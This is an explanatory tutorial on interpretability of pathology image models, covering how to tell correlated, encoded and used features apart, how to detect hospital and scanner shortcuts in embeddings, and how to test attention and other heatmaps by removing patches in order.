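# Interpretability of vision models on histopathology images: testing which features the model actually uses

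## Tissue images, the models that read them, and three questions about a feature

Histopathology is the study of disease in thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan their glass slides, and researchers train neural networks on the scans to predict a diagnosis, a mutation in the tumour's DNA or how long a patient will live. This field is called computational pathology. A network might output an 83% probability of high-grade cancer without indicating which properties of the tissue led to that prediction. Interpretability research tries to identify those properties, which is difficult in histopathology because they tend to occur together. For example, tumours with large nuclei also tend to have crowded cells and damaged glands, so an explanation based on any one of these properties can fit the predictions well even if the network doesn't use it.

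One popular description is a cell-arrangement summary, a set of numbers, such as cell density or how strongly cells cluster, computed from the cells' positions and often their types. Without knowing what the images show and how the network processes them, it is hard to judge whether such a summary captures what the network uses or only correlates with it.

### What an H&E slide shows

Technicians fix a tissue sample in formaldehyde, embed it in paraffin wax and cut it into sections 2 to 5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so they then stain the sections, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the protein fibres between cells pink. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to pathology for computer scientists,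 stresses that this is a manual craft and that every step can leave traces in the image, such as folds, bubbles and uneven colour. Such traces can also reveal which hospital or scanner a slide came from.

A gland appears as a ring of cells around a hollow centre. Stroma, the pink supporting tissue between the glands, has thin, stretched nuclei. Lymphocytes, usually the most common immune cells on a slide, appear as small, round, very dark nuclei with hardly any pink around them. In a tumour, the glands may fuse or disappear, and the nuclei often become larger and less regular.

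Pathologists start at low magnification (a 2× or 4× objective) to judge the tumour's overall architecture, including its border, dead tissue and crowded cells. They then go to 20× or 40× to examine individual nuclei and dividing cells. *Grading of invasive breast carcinoma* explains that, in the Nottingham system for breast cancer, the pathologist gives a score of 1 to 3 each for gland formation, nuclear pleomorphism (how abnormal the nuclei look) and the count of dividing cells. Gland formation scores 1 if there are glands in more than 75% of the tumour and 3 if there are glands in less than 10%. *Beyond Sulfation*, a 2026 breast cancer study, includes nuclear size among its criteria for pleomorphism. Nuclei less than 1.5 times the size of benign ones score 1, and nuclei more than twice the benign size score 3. Nuclear size is therefore a convenient feature to ask about, because pathologists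 already name it and software can measure it.

Even pathologists don't always grade by the feature they say they use. In *What Was I Thinking?* (Bombari, Mora and colleagues, 2012), 20 pathologists graded nuclei in 20 prostate cancers. They saw each cancer twice, in two fields with matching nuclei, once after a low-power image of well-formed glands and once after an image of solid, disorderly growth. The mean nuclear grade was 2.02 after the well-formed glands and 2.42 after the solid growth, and all 20 pathologists shifted in the same direction. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at slightly larger and darker nuclei after the solid image, but this explained only about 11% of the shift. When the same pathologists graded nuclei cut out of their surroundings, nine gave grades that correlated with nuclear size but not with the other three properties measured. Someone who saw only that result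 would conclude that those nine grade by size, and would miss the effect of tissue architecture.

### From slide to prediction

A model might predict from a slide whether a breast tumour is high-grade. The scan of a large sample at 40× can exceed 100,000 × 100,000 pixels, which is too many for a network to process at once, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into patches. An image of that size filled with tissue would give roughly 150,000 patches of 256 × 256 pixels.

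Magnification determines what a patch can show. At 40× (about 0.25 µm per pixel), a 256-pixel patch spans 64 µm, a handful of cells. At 5× it spans about half a millimetre, enough to show whole glands, but the nuclei lose their detail. Song, Jaume and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* that models can tell lung cancer subtypes apart at 5×, whereas predicting a mutation usually requires 20× or more.

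An encoder, usually a large pretrained network, then converts each patch into an embedding, for example a list of 1,024 numbers, which is about 200 times smaller than the patch. The encoder is normally frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the rest of the model trains. Song and colleagues explain that this is because a graphics processor's memory can't hold the whole network and all the patches of a slide at once. Freezing matters for interpretation because the later stages can't recover information that the encoder learned to discard during its earlier training.

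Most current encoders are pathology foundation models, large networks that learn from many tissue images without task labels and produce embeddings that can be used for many tasks. Well-known examples such as UNI, Virchow2 and Phikon work on patches, while others produce an embedding for a whole slide. *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026) presents more efficient models for whole slides and for the surroundings of tumour cells. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review from August 2026, argues that patch-level foundation models add no interpretability of their own and that slide-level ones make even attention weights harder to access.

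The slide has one label, "high-grade" or "not", and its patches have none. Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning (MIL). The standard way to pool the patches comes from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, who take a weighted average of the patch embeddings and let a small network set the weights:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\mathbf{h}_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\}}$$

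Here $\mathbf{h}_k$ is the embedding of patch $k$, $K$ is the number of patches, and the matrix $\mathbf{V}$ and the vector $\mathbf{w}$ are learned. The exponentials make every weight $a_k$ positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. A final classifier turns the slide embedding $\mathbf{z}$ into a probability. Because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, the paper also proposes a "gated" version, which multiplies $\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)$ element by element by $\mathrm{sigm}(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_k)$, a second learned term with values between 0 and 1.

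This formula does not include the positions of the patches, so shuffling all 150,000 leaves $\mathbf{z}$ unchanged. Ilse and colleagues intended this, since they treat a slide as an unordered bag. With a patch-level encoder, the model can respond to how cells are arranged within a patch and to how common each kind of patch is, but not to whether two patches are neighbours. Anyone who claims that such a model uses the large-scale arrangement of cells needs to explain how that arrangement shows up inside single patches. Graph networks and transformers that pass information between patches can avoid this limit.

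Ilse and colleagues also hoped that high weights would mark the patches that trigger the label, and heatmaps of the weights have since become the field's default explanation. Innani and colleagues caution that the weights, though a real part of the computation, need not reflect how much a patch matters to the outcome. Each weight also applies to a whole patch, so it can't show whether the model used the size of the nuclei or something else in the patch.

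### Correlated, encoded, used

"The model relies on nuclear size" can mean three things. Nuclear size may correlate with the label, which would be true of the tumours even if nobody had trained a model. It may be encoded, so that someone can recover it from the model's internal numbers. Or the model may use it, so that changing nuclear size while holding everything else fixed changes the prediction. A correlation between nuclear size and the model's output, rather than the label, does involve the model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model uses nuclear size.

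An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Two high-grade tumours have nuclei 12 and 11 µm wide, and glands in 5% and 8% of their area. Two low-grade tumours have nuclei 8 and 7 µm wide, and glands in 80% and 85% of their area. The encoder's embedding consists of just two numbers, nuclear width and the percentage of area filled by glands. Model A predicts "high-grade" when glands fill less than 10% of the area, and model B does so when nuclei are wider than 10 µm. Both classify all four tumours correctly. Nuclear width separates the grades perfectly and can be read off the embedding, which is the same for both models, but only model B uses it. To see this from the predictions, we need a case the collection lacks, such as a tumour with 7 µm nuclei and glands in 5% of its area. Model A would predict "high-grade" for this tumour, and model B would predict "low-grade".

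Suppose model C has an encoder that outputs only the gland percentage. A straight line fitted to the four slides still recovers nuclear width from that percentage to within half a micrometre. By the definition above, the model encodes nuclear size on these slides, even though it does not measure nuclei. Whether a feature can be recovered always depends on the set of slides, and this fit would fail on slides where gland percentage and nuclear width were not correlated.

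A feature can also matter to a model without correlating with the label. Suppose model D predicts "high-grade" when tumour nuclei are more than 1.5 times as wide as the benign nuclei on the same slide. Laboratory processing shrinks some samples more than others, so suppose also that the benign nuclei measure 6 µm on half the slides of each grade and 8 µm on the other half. Their width is then unrelated to grade. Yet for a tumour with 11 µm nuclei, replacing 6 µm benign nuclei with 8 µm ones lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.4 and flips the prediction.

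Similar gaps appear in trained networks, though the clearest demonstrations come from outside pathology. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the practice of training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a language model's internal numbers. A main limitation he identifies is that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a probe's success shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it to make predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed this with synthetic data, in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise unrelated to the model's task.

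Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both encoding and use in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network keeps one vector for each part of the image and one summary vector. To test encoding, they trained linear probes to predict the count from these vectors. To test use, they ran the network on two versions of an image with different numbers of shapes, copied a vector from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the predicted count changed. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that vector had no effect until the last layers. Swapping the vectors at the shapes' own positions changed predictions in the middle layers, even though those vectors encoded the count only weakly there. By the last layers they encoded it accurately,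 but swapping them no longer had any effect.

So a failed read-out doesn't show that a feature is unused, either. This was a toy task with one trained network and 20 image pairs, and Huang and Chang call their explanation of the pattern preliminary. The result shows that the mismatch can occur in vision transformers, the type of network behind many pathology encoders, but not how often it occurs in those encoders.

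### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and plausible if experts find it sensible. This distinction, in roughly this form, comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which also warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For model A above, most pathologists would find "this tumour has large, irregular nuclei" plausible, but it would be unfaithful. "This slide has the blue tint of one particular scanner" might be a faithful explanation of some other model, even though no pathologist would find it plausible.

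Plausibility is easy to check by asking a pathologist, but faithfulness is hard to check because there is no independent record of the model's reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers judge faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and calls this an open validation problem.

The vocabulary is even messier in pathology, and the review by Innani and colleagues tries to settle it by defining seven terms. Interpretability means that a pathologist can follow the model from its own structure or outputs, while explainability concerns evidence added alongside a prediction, such as a heatmap. Transparency concerns documentation, justifiability concerns whether a hospital can defend deploying the system, and contestability concerns whether people can challenge its output. The other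 two terms matter most here. Causal validity means that a highlighted feature influences the prediction, which is close to "used". Causability means that the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding, which is close to "plausible".

The review distinguishes causal validity from fidelity, which it uses to mean whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. In practice the distinction is small, because it gives the same example test for both, removing the highlighted region and seeing whether the prediction gets worse.

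Innani and colleagues' survey of more than 100 studies classifies methods by whether they are built into the model or applied afterwards, whether they are tied to one architecture, and whether they explain a single case or the model's general behaviour. It also groups them into five families. Backpropagation-based methods trace the output back to pixels or patches (attention maps are included here for convenience). Perturbation-based methods alter the input and record how the output changes. Feature-based methods attribute the output to measured quantities such as cell density, while concept-based methods use named patterns such as necrosis. Example-based methods retrieve similar cases or construct altered ones. The survey concludes that only a few studies test causal influence, clinical concepts and stability across hospitals in combination.

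Whether clinics need explanations at all is disputed. The review cites a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability as recommended. That seems reasonable for deployment, but someone who claims that a model works by measuring nuclei still needs evidence for that claim.

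### What each kind of test can establish

The review groups methods into families mainly by how they work. Grouping tests by what a positive result would prove is more useful for judging a claim about a feature.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Measures the feature on many slides and compares it with the label or the prediction | The two go together on these slides | Whether the model encodes the feature at all |
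| Read-out | Trains a probe to predict the feature from frozen embeddings | The feature is encoded, on slides like these | Whether the prediction depends on it |
| Removal | Masks a region, or deletes part of the embedding, and reruns the model | The prediction depends on something in the deleted part, or on the damage | Which property mattered |
| Controlled change | Alters one feature, holds the rest fixed and reruns the model | The model uses the feature, over the range tested | Whether the rest really stayed fixed |

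Blacking out part of a patch to remove a feature creates an image unlike any tissue, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it in from neighbouring tissue instead.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. For example, a model might predict "high-grade" whenever glands are scarce or nuclei are large. On a slide with both, shrinking the nuclei wouldn't change the prediction, even though the model uses nuclear size.

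Controlled change gives the strongest evidence but is the hardest to carry out, because it is hard to alter one feature of tissue without altering others. Enlarging every nucleus in a patch while keeping its centre fixed also narrows the gaps between nuclei, makes some of them touch, and turns the whole patch bluer, though a cell-arrangement summary computed from the centres stays the same. If the prediction changes, nuclear size, crowding and colour could each explain it.

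## Checking whether the model reads the hospital, scanner or stain

Colour is worth ruling out before testing nuclear size or crowding, because it often reveals which hospital a slide comes from. Suppose hospital A treats mostly high-grade tumours and stains its slides darker than hospital B. A network could then predict grade fairly well from the darkness of the stain. Its predictions would also correlate with nuclear size, so a researcher who tested nuclear size first might stop there. A feature that a model uses in place of the intended one is called a shortcut. Here the shortcut is a technical signal, meaning image variation from staining, scanning or the hospital of origin.

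The usual check is to split the data by hospital, try to predict the hospital from the embeddings, compare neighbours in embedding space, and test the model on a set of slides in which hospital and diagnosis are uncorrelated.

### Splitting the data by hospital

Much of the field trains on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from hundreds of contributing sites. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained a network to identify which site submitted each slide, for six types of cancer (*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, 2021). They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random slide from the right site a higher score than a random slide from elsewhere (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for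 clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of this accuracy. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of slides to match each other, left the average above 0.85 with every method they tried.

That network was trained to identify the site. To test whether site also affects networks trained for other tasks, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on one part of the data and test on the rest. Standard cross-validation puts slides from the same site in both the training and test sets. Preserved-site cross-validation, their alternative, keeps all slides from a site in the same set and uses an optimisation routine to group the sites so that each part of the data has a similar mix of outcomes.

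Across 58 features, AUROC fell by an average of 0.069 with the stricter split. Of the 56 features the networks could predict under the standard split, 20 were no longer significantly detectable under the stricter one. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. In breast cancer, the AUROC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance. The networks still predicted the grade of head and neck tumours as well as before, and distinguished lobular from ductal breast cancer almost as well.

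A drop doesn't prove that a network read the stain. Howard and colleagues point out that a real biological association found at only one hospital would also disappear under the stricter split. They have more direct evidence from the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with the standard split wrongly predicted African ancestry there significantly more often than networks trained without that site's slides. This would be expected if the standard-split networks had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry, although only three of the 20 patients there had European ancestry.

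Splitting by patient, which is common practice, doesn't solve this, because patients from the same site can still end up in both the training and the test data. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in WSI-VQA, a widely used benchmark for models that answer questions about slides. No patient appears in both sets, but every test patient comes from a site that also contributed training data.

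### Predicting the hospital from the embeddings

The next step is to freeze the encoder and train a linear probe to predict the hospital from its features. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions and identified the institution with 70% accuracy, even though the features came from a network pretrained only on non-medical images. When the same architecture was trained to classify TCGA cancers, accuracy rose above 86%.

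Pathology foundation models still encode which hospital a patch came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten public models on 2,000 TCGA patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear classifier predicted the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, accuracy was 99.3% for the centre but only 83% for the cancer type. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD studied 20 models with the company Aignostics and reports 88% to 98% accuracy in predicting the hospital.

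Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on embeddings of 6,756 whole slides. It recovered the institution with an AUROC of 0.955 for CONCH, whose patch embeddings they averaged, and 0.980 for TITAN, which produces slide embeddings directly. These figures are harder to interpret because many institutions sent TCGA only some types of cancer. A probe that recognises liver tissue can therefore rule out every institution that sent none, and Zhang and colleagues describe no control for this. They also split the data by slide, so slides from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. These embeddings very likely encode the institution, but staining and scanning may contribute less to the scores than they appear to.

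### Comparing neighbours in embedding space

An embedding can encode both the hospital and the tissue type almost perfectly, in which case two accurate probes don't show which of them matters more to its structure. PathoROB, the benchmark that BIFOLD and Aignostics developed, addresses this with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of each patch in embedding space and counts two kinds:

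$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i+\sum_i \mathrm{OS}_i}$$

For patch $i$, $\mathrm{SO}_i$ is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from another hospital, and $\mathrm{OS}_i$ is the number with another class from the same hospital. The index leaves out neighbours that share both class and hospital with the patch, or neither, because they can't separate the two influences. It runs from 0, when all the counted neighbours share only the patch's hospital, to 1, when they all share only its class.

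Here is an invented example with three patches and $k=5$:

| Patch | Same class, same hospital (ignored) | Same class, other hospital (SO) | Other class, same hospital (OS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal, hospital A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The index is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, so hospital outweighs biology. The third patch contributes nothing.

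*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that Kömen and colleagues found PathoROB scores between 0.463 and 0.877 across 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recomputed the index for 20 encoders on one PathoROB dataset, which contains tumour and normal patches from lymph nodes. The scores ranged much more widely, from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the value of $k$ used.

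Grisi and colleagues also found that only 10% to 46% of the lymph node patches affected the score, depending on the encoder. The rest, like the third patch above, had no informative neighbour among the nearest 11. The excluded patches differ between encoders, so two scores can describe different tissue. Their alternative measure searches outward from every patch until it finds five neighbours of each informative kind, then compares the average distances. By this measure, hospital outweighed biology in 12.9% of patches for Virchow2, which had the best median, and in 99.3% for Hibou-L. The ranking of encoders barely changed, and the accuracy of a simple hospital probe predicted it closely (a rank correlation of −0.94), so the probe may be enough for choosing between encoders.

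De Jong and colleagues use the name "robustness index" for a different quantity. They divide the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital, with $k=50$ and without ignoring any neighbours. This ratio has no upper limit, and values above 1 mean that biology dominates. For the three patches above it would be 12 / 13, or 0.92, instead of 0.4. Of their ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

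### Separating hospital from diagnosis

If a classifier gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, embedding distances directly determine its predictions. De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of such a classifier on breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre were irrelevant, about one in five of the neighbours that caused an error would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre in over 95% of errors.

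Unlike nearest-neighbour classifiers, most pathology classifiers learn weights, and could give the hospital signal very little weight. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches as the nearest-neighbour classifier. This may mean that the hospital signal affects both, but some patches may just be hard for any classifier.

A better test breaks the link between hospital and diagnosis. Suppose the training data contain 90 tumour patches and 10 normal ones from hospital A, and 10 tumour patches and 90 normal ones from hospital B. A classifier that labels everything from hospital A as tumour and everything from hospital B as normal is right 90% of the time on data with these proportions. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a test set with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, and to 10% on one with the original proportions reversed.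 A classifier that ignores the hospital should do about equally well on all three sets, provided the tissue is equally difficult to classify. Training a second classifier on balanced data shows how much accuracy is possible without the shortcut.

BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Grisi and colleagues found that, in linear probes, encoders with higher median scores on their distance measure lost less accuracy to such shortcuts. According to BIFOLD, corrections applied after an encoder is trained reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) instead retrains ten encoders and evaluates them with PathoROB.

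### Training with nuclear masks

If hospital signals mislead ordinary networks, training a network to focus on the nuclei should improve its performance at new hospitals. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, tried this for detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They used slides from five Dutch medical centres, training on one centre at a time and testing on the other four.

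They paired each training image $x$ with a mask $x'$, a black-and-white image that marks which pixels belong to nuclei. The mask keeps the size, shape and position of the nuclei but none of their colour or texture. The network, a standard convolutional one called ResNet-50, processed both images, and training minimised

$$L=\lambda\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}'\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{BCE}(y,\hat{y})+\mathrm{BCE}(y,\hat{y}')$$

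Here $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are the network's internal features for the image and the mask, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ are its predictions, and $y$ is the correct label. BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises wrong predictions, most heavily when they are confident. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, pulls the features of the tissue image towards those of the mask. Half the time, Tomar and colleagues blacked out everything except the nuclei in the tissue image, which made its features easier to match to the mask's. During testing, the network received only ordinary H&E images.

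| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, other four centres | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| Primary breast cancer | 71.7% | 78.8% |
| Cancers of six other organs | 65.6% | 70.6% |

The models in both columns were trained with random changes to colour and sharpness. Without these changes, accuracy on the other four centres was 62.4% with ordinary training and 89.2% with masks.

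Further tests indicate that the mask-trained networks used nuclei. When Tomar and colleagues removed the nuclei and filled the gaps from the surrounding tissue, these networks found almost no tumours. Filling the nuclei with a flat dark colour hardly affected accuracy, so the texture inside them mattered little. Enlarging the dark areas blurs the outlines of the nuclei but leaves their positions roughly the same, and it lowered accuracy for every training method. This suggests that the networks need more than cell positions, though the larger dark areas also hide some of the tissue between the nuclei.

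The gain is weaker evidence of which features a network uses after ordinary training. Ordinary networks must have relied partly on something that didn't carry over to new hospitals, and the 23-point improvement from random colour and sharpness changes alone suggests that colour was a large part of it. But they may have used nuclei as well, since a network that combines nuclear size with stain colour would also lose accuracy at a new hospital and benefit from the masks. The experiment also doesn't separate nuclear morphology from cell arrangement, because each mask contains both. It covers one task and mostly one architecture, and a competing method that doesn't use masks did better on kidney and endometrial cancers.

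### Showing that a classifier uses the signal

A classifier can ignore a hospital signal in its embeddings, just as model A ignored nuclear width in the earlier four-tumour example, so each classifier needs its own test.

The most direct test is to scan the same glass slide on two scanners and compare the predictions. The tissue and stain are identical, so if the prediction changes by more than it does between two scans on the same machine, the classifier uses something the scanner adds. To test the effect of staining, a laboratory can cut neighbouring sections from one tissue block and stain them differently, although the sections will not match cell for cell. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to remove scanner-related features from the embedding, or change the stain in generated images.

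*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled staining and scanning experiments with seven models on soft tissue tumours. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust to changes in stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. However, TITAN's embeddings revealed the institution in the probing study above, and Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital from Virchow's embeddings with 94% balanced accuracy. The tasks and slides differ, but together these results suggest that a classifier can make fairly stable predictions from embeddings that strongly encode the hospital.

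## Finding where the model looks, and testing the heatmap

A classifier can be robust to changes of scanner and stain and still depend on the wrong tissue. To find out which parts of a slide matter to the prediction, researchers usually make a heatmap by scoring every patch and colouring the slide by score. Different scoring methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same prediction, so a heatmap needs to be tested before anyone draws biological conclusions from it.

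### How the main heatmaps work

Attention heatmaps show the weights $a_k$ from the MIL formula, which the model already computes for every prediction. A transformer has several layers of attention, which software has to merge into one map. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for high-grade cancer from evidence against it.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. The simplest ones take the gradient of the output with respect to a patch's embedding and either square it or multiply it by the embedding. They can fail when the predicted probability is extreme, such as 99.9%, because a small change to any patch then barely changes the output. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

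Grad-CAM uses gradients to draw a map inside a single patch. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. For a class $c$, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_m^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^m_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m^c A^m\Big)$$

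Here $y^c$ is the class score, $A^m_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $m$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. A feature map gets a large weight $\alpha_m^c$ if raising its values would raise the class score. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap omits evidence against the class. Software then enlarges the small grid $L^c$ to the size of the patch, which blurs it. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared several methods on lymph node patches and found that Grad-CAM gave the coarsest maps.

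Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units feeding into that unit, roughly in proportion to their contributions, while keeping the total constant. A patch's share is positive if the patch supports the prediction and negative if it counts against the prediction.

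The single-patch score is the easiest to understand. The researcher gives the model one patch as if it were the whole slide, records the prediction and repeats this for every patch. The score misses any effect that depends on a combination of patches.

### A high attention weight with no effect

A hypothetical slide with three patches shows how attention can mislead. Suppose the final classifier is linear. Each patch then has its own score for "high-grade", and the slide's score is the attention-weighted average of the patch scores. A logistic function turns the slide's score into a probability. Removing a patch scales up the remaining weights proportionally so that they again add up to 1.

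| Patch | Attention weight | Patch score | Prediction from this patch alone | Prediction without this patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 95% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.1 | −5 | 1% | 84% |

The slide's score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 1, which gives a probability of 73%. Patch 1 has by far the most attention, but removing it changes nothing. Patch 3 has the least, and removing it raises the prediction by 11 points. In general, removing patch $k$ changes the slide's score $S$ by

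$$S_{\text{without }k}-S=\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(S-s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the patch's own score. The effect depends on the attention weight, but also on how far the patch's score lies from the slide's. Patch 1 has exactly the slide's score, so its large weight makes no difference.

Patch 1 alone gives the same 73% as the whole slide. It is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, because the other two patches together give the same result. Its score would be fairly high in a heatmap that tests each patch alone, but zero in one that removes one patch at a time. Readers need to be told which method a heatmap uses.

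Trained models can fail on both counts. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) kept only the patches that attention had selected, and macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight) fell by 0.078. When they removed those patches instead, the predictions barely changed. Li and Su were arguing for their own alternative to attention, but anyone can repeat the removal test on a new model.

### Removing patches in order

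The test goes as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap and rank the patches from highest to lowest score.
2. Divide the ranking into 100 groups of equal size.
3. Remove the top group, run the model on the remaining patches and record the prediction. Remove the next group as well, and continue until no patches are left.
4. Plot the prediction against the fraction of patches removed.
5. Repeat this from the bottom of the ranking upwards, and again in random order.

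With a faithful heatmap, the prediction should fall quickly when the highest-scoring patches go first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones do. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, call this procedure patch flipping and measure the gap between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=\mathrm{AUPC}_{\text{lowest first}}-\mathrm{AUPC}_{\text{highest first}},\qquad \mathrm{AUPC}=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f(X_m)$$

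SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain, AUPC is the area under a perturbation curve, and $f(X_m)$ is the model's output after $m$ groups are removed. A random ranking has an SRG of about zero.

The three-patch slide gives these curves, leaving out the final step with no patches:

| Order of removal | Whole slide | One patch removed | Two removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention first | 73% | 73% | 1% | 49% |
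| Lowest attention first | 73% | 84% | 73% | 77% |
| Highest single-patch score first | 73% | 54% | 1% | 42% |
| Lowest single-patch score first | 73% | 84% | 95% | 84% |

The gap is 28 points for attention and 42 for the single-patch score. Attention beats a random order here even though its top patch has no effect, so this comparison is an easy test to pass.

For some heatmaps, removing the highest-scoring patches hurts the model much more than removing random ones. *CAMELYON16* is a public collection of lymph node slides on which pathologists have outlined the breast cancer metastases. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) reports that, on these slides, removing the highest-scoring 10% of patches lowered the model's AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing the same number at random lowered it only to 0.961.

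A flat curve is harder to interpret. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) ran a deletion test on lung cancer slides with TransMIL, a widely used transformer model. Deleting TransMIL's 256 top-ranked patches lowered the probability of the correct class by only 0.001. Saturation may be one reason, since a slide may contain thousands of tumour patches, leaving plenty of evidence after 256 are deleted. But when the paper's own method ranked the patches for TransMIL, the drop was 0.046, so saturation is probably not the whole explanation.

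Very small tumours cause the opposite problem. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) points out that the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of a large image. On a slide with 150,000 patches, that is fewer than 15 patches, but a 1% step removes 1,500. The first step would delete all the evidence, so the test couldn't distinguish a heatmap that ranks the tumour first from one that ranks it 1,400th. The paper therefore starts with much smaller steps and makes them progressively larger.

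### Six methods in 60 settings

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues applied patch flipping to ten datasets. Four were for classification tasks: finding metastases in lymph nodes, telling two types of lung cancer apart, predicting HPV infection in head and neck cancer, and predicting a TP53 mutation in lung cancer. In two breast cancer datasets, the models predicted a number, either the activity of the gene AURKA or a score for defective DNA repair. In the other four, they predicted survival. For each dataset, the researchers trained an attention model, a transformer and a Mamba model, which processes the patches as a sequence. They trained each with embeddings from two encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, for a total of 60 settings.

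In each setting, they ranked six heatmap methods and a random baseline on every slide, with 1 as the best rank. The single-patch score had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention, squared gradients and gradient times input had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Overall, these three were closer to the random baseline than to the top three methods.

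LRP did best for transformers, and the single-patch score did best for attention and Mamba models. This makes sense, since a transformer passes information between patches, which scoring a patch on its own can't capture. Changing the encoder hardly affected the ranking.

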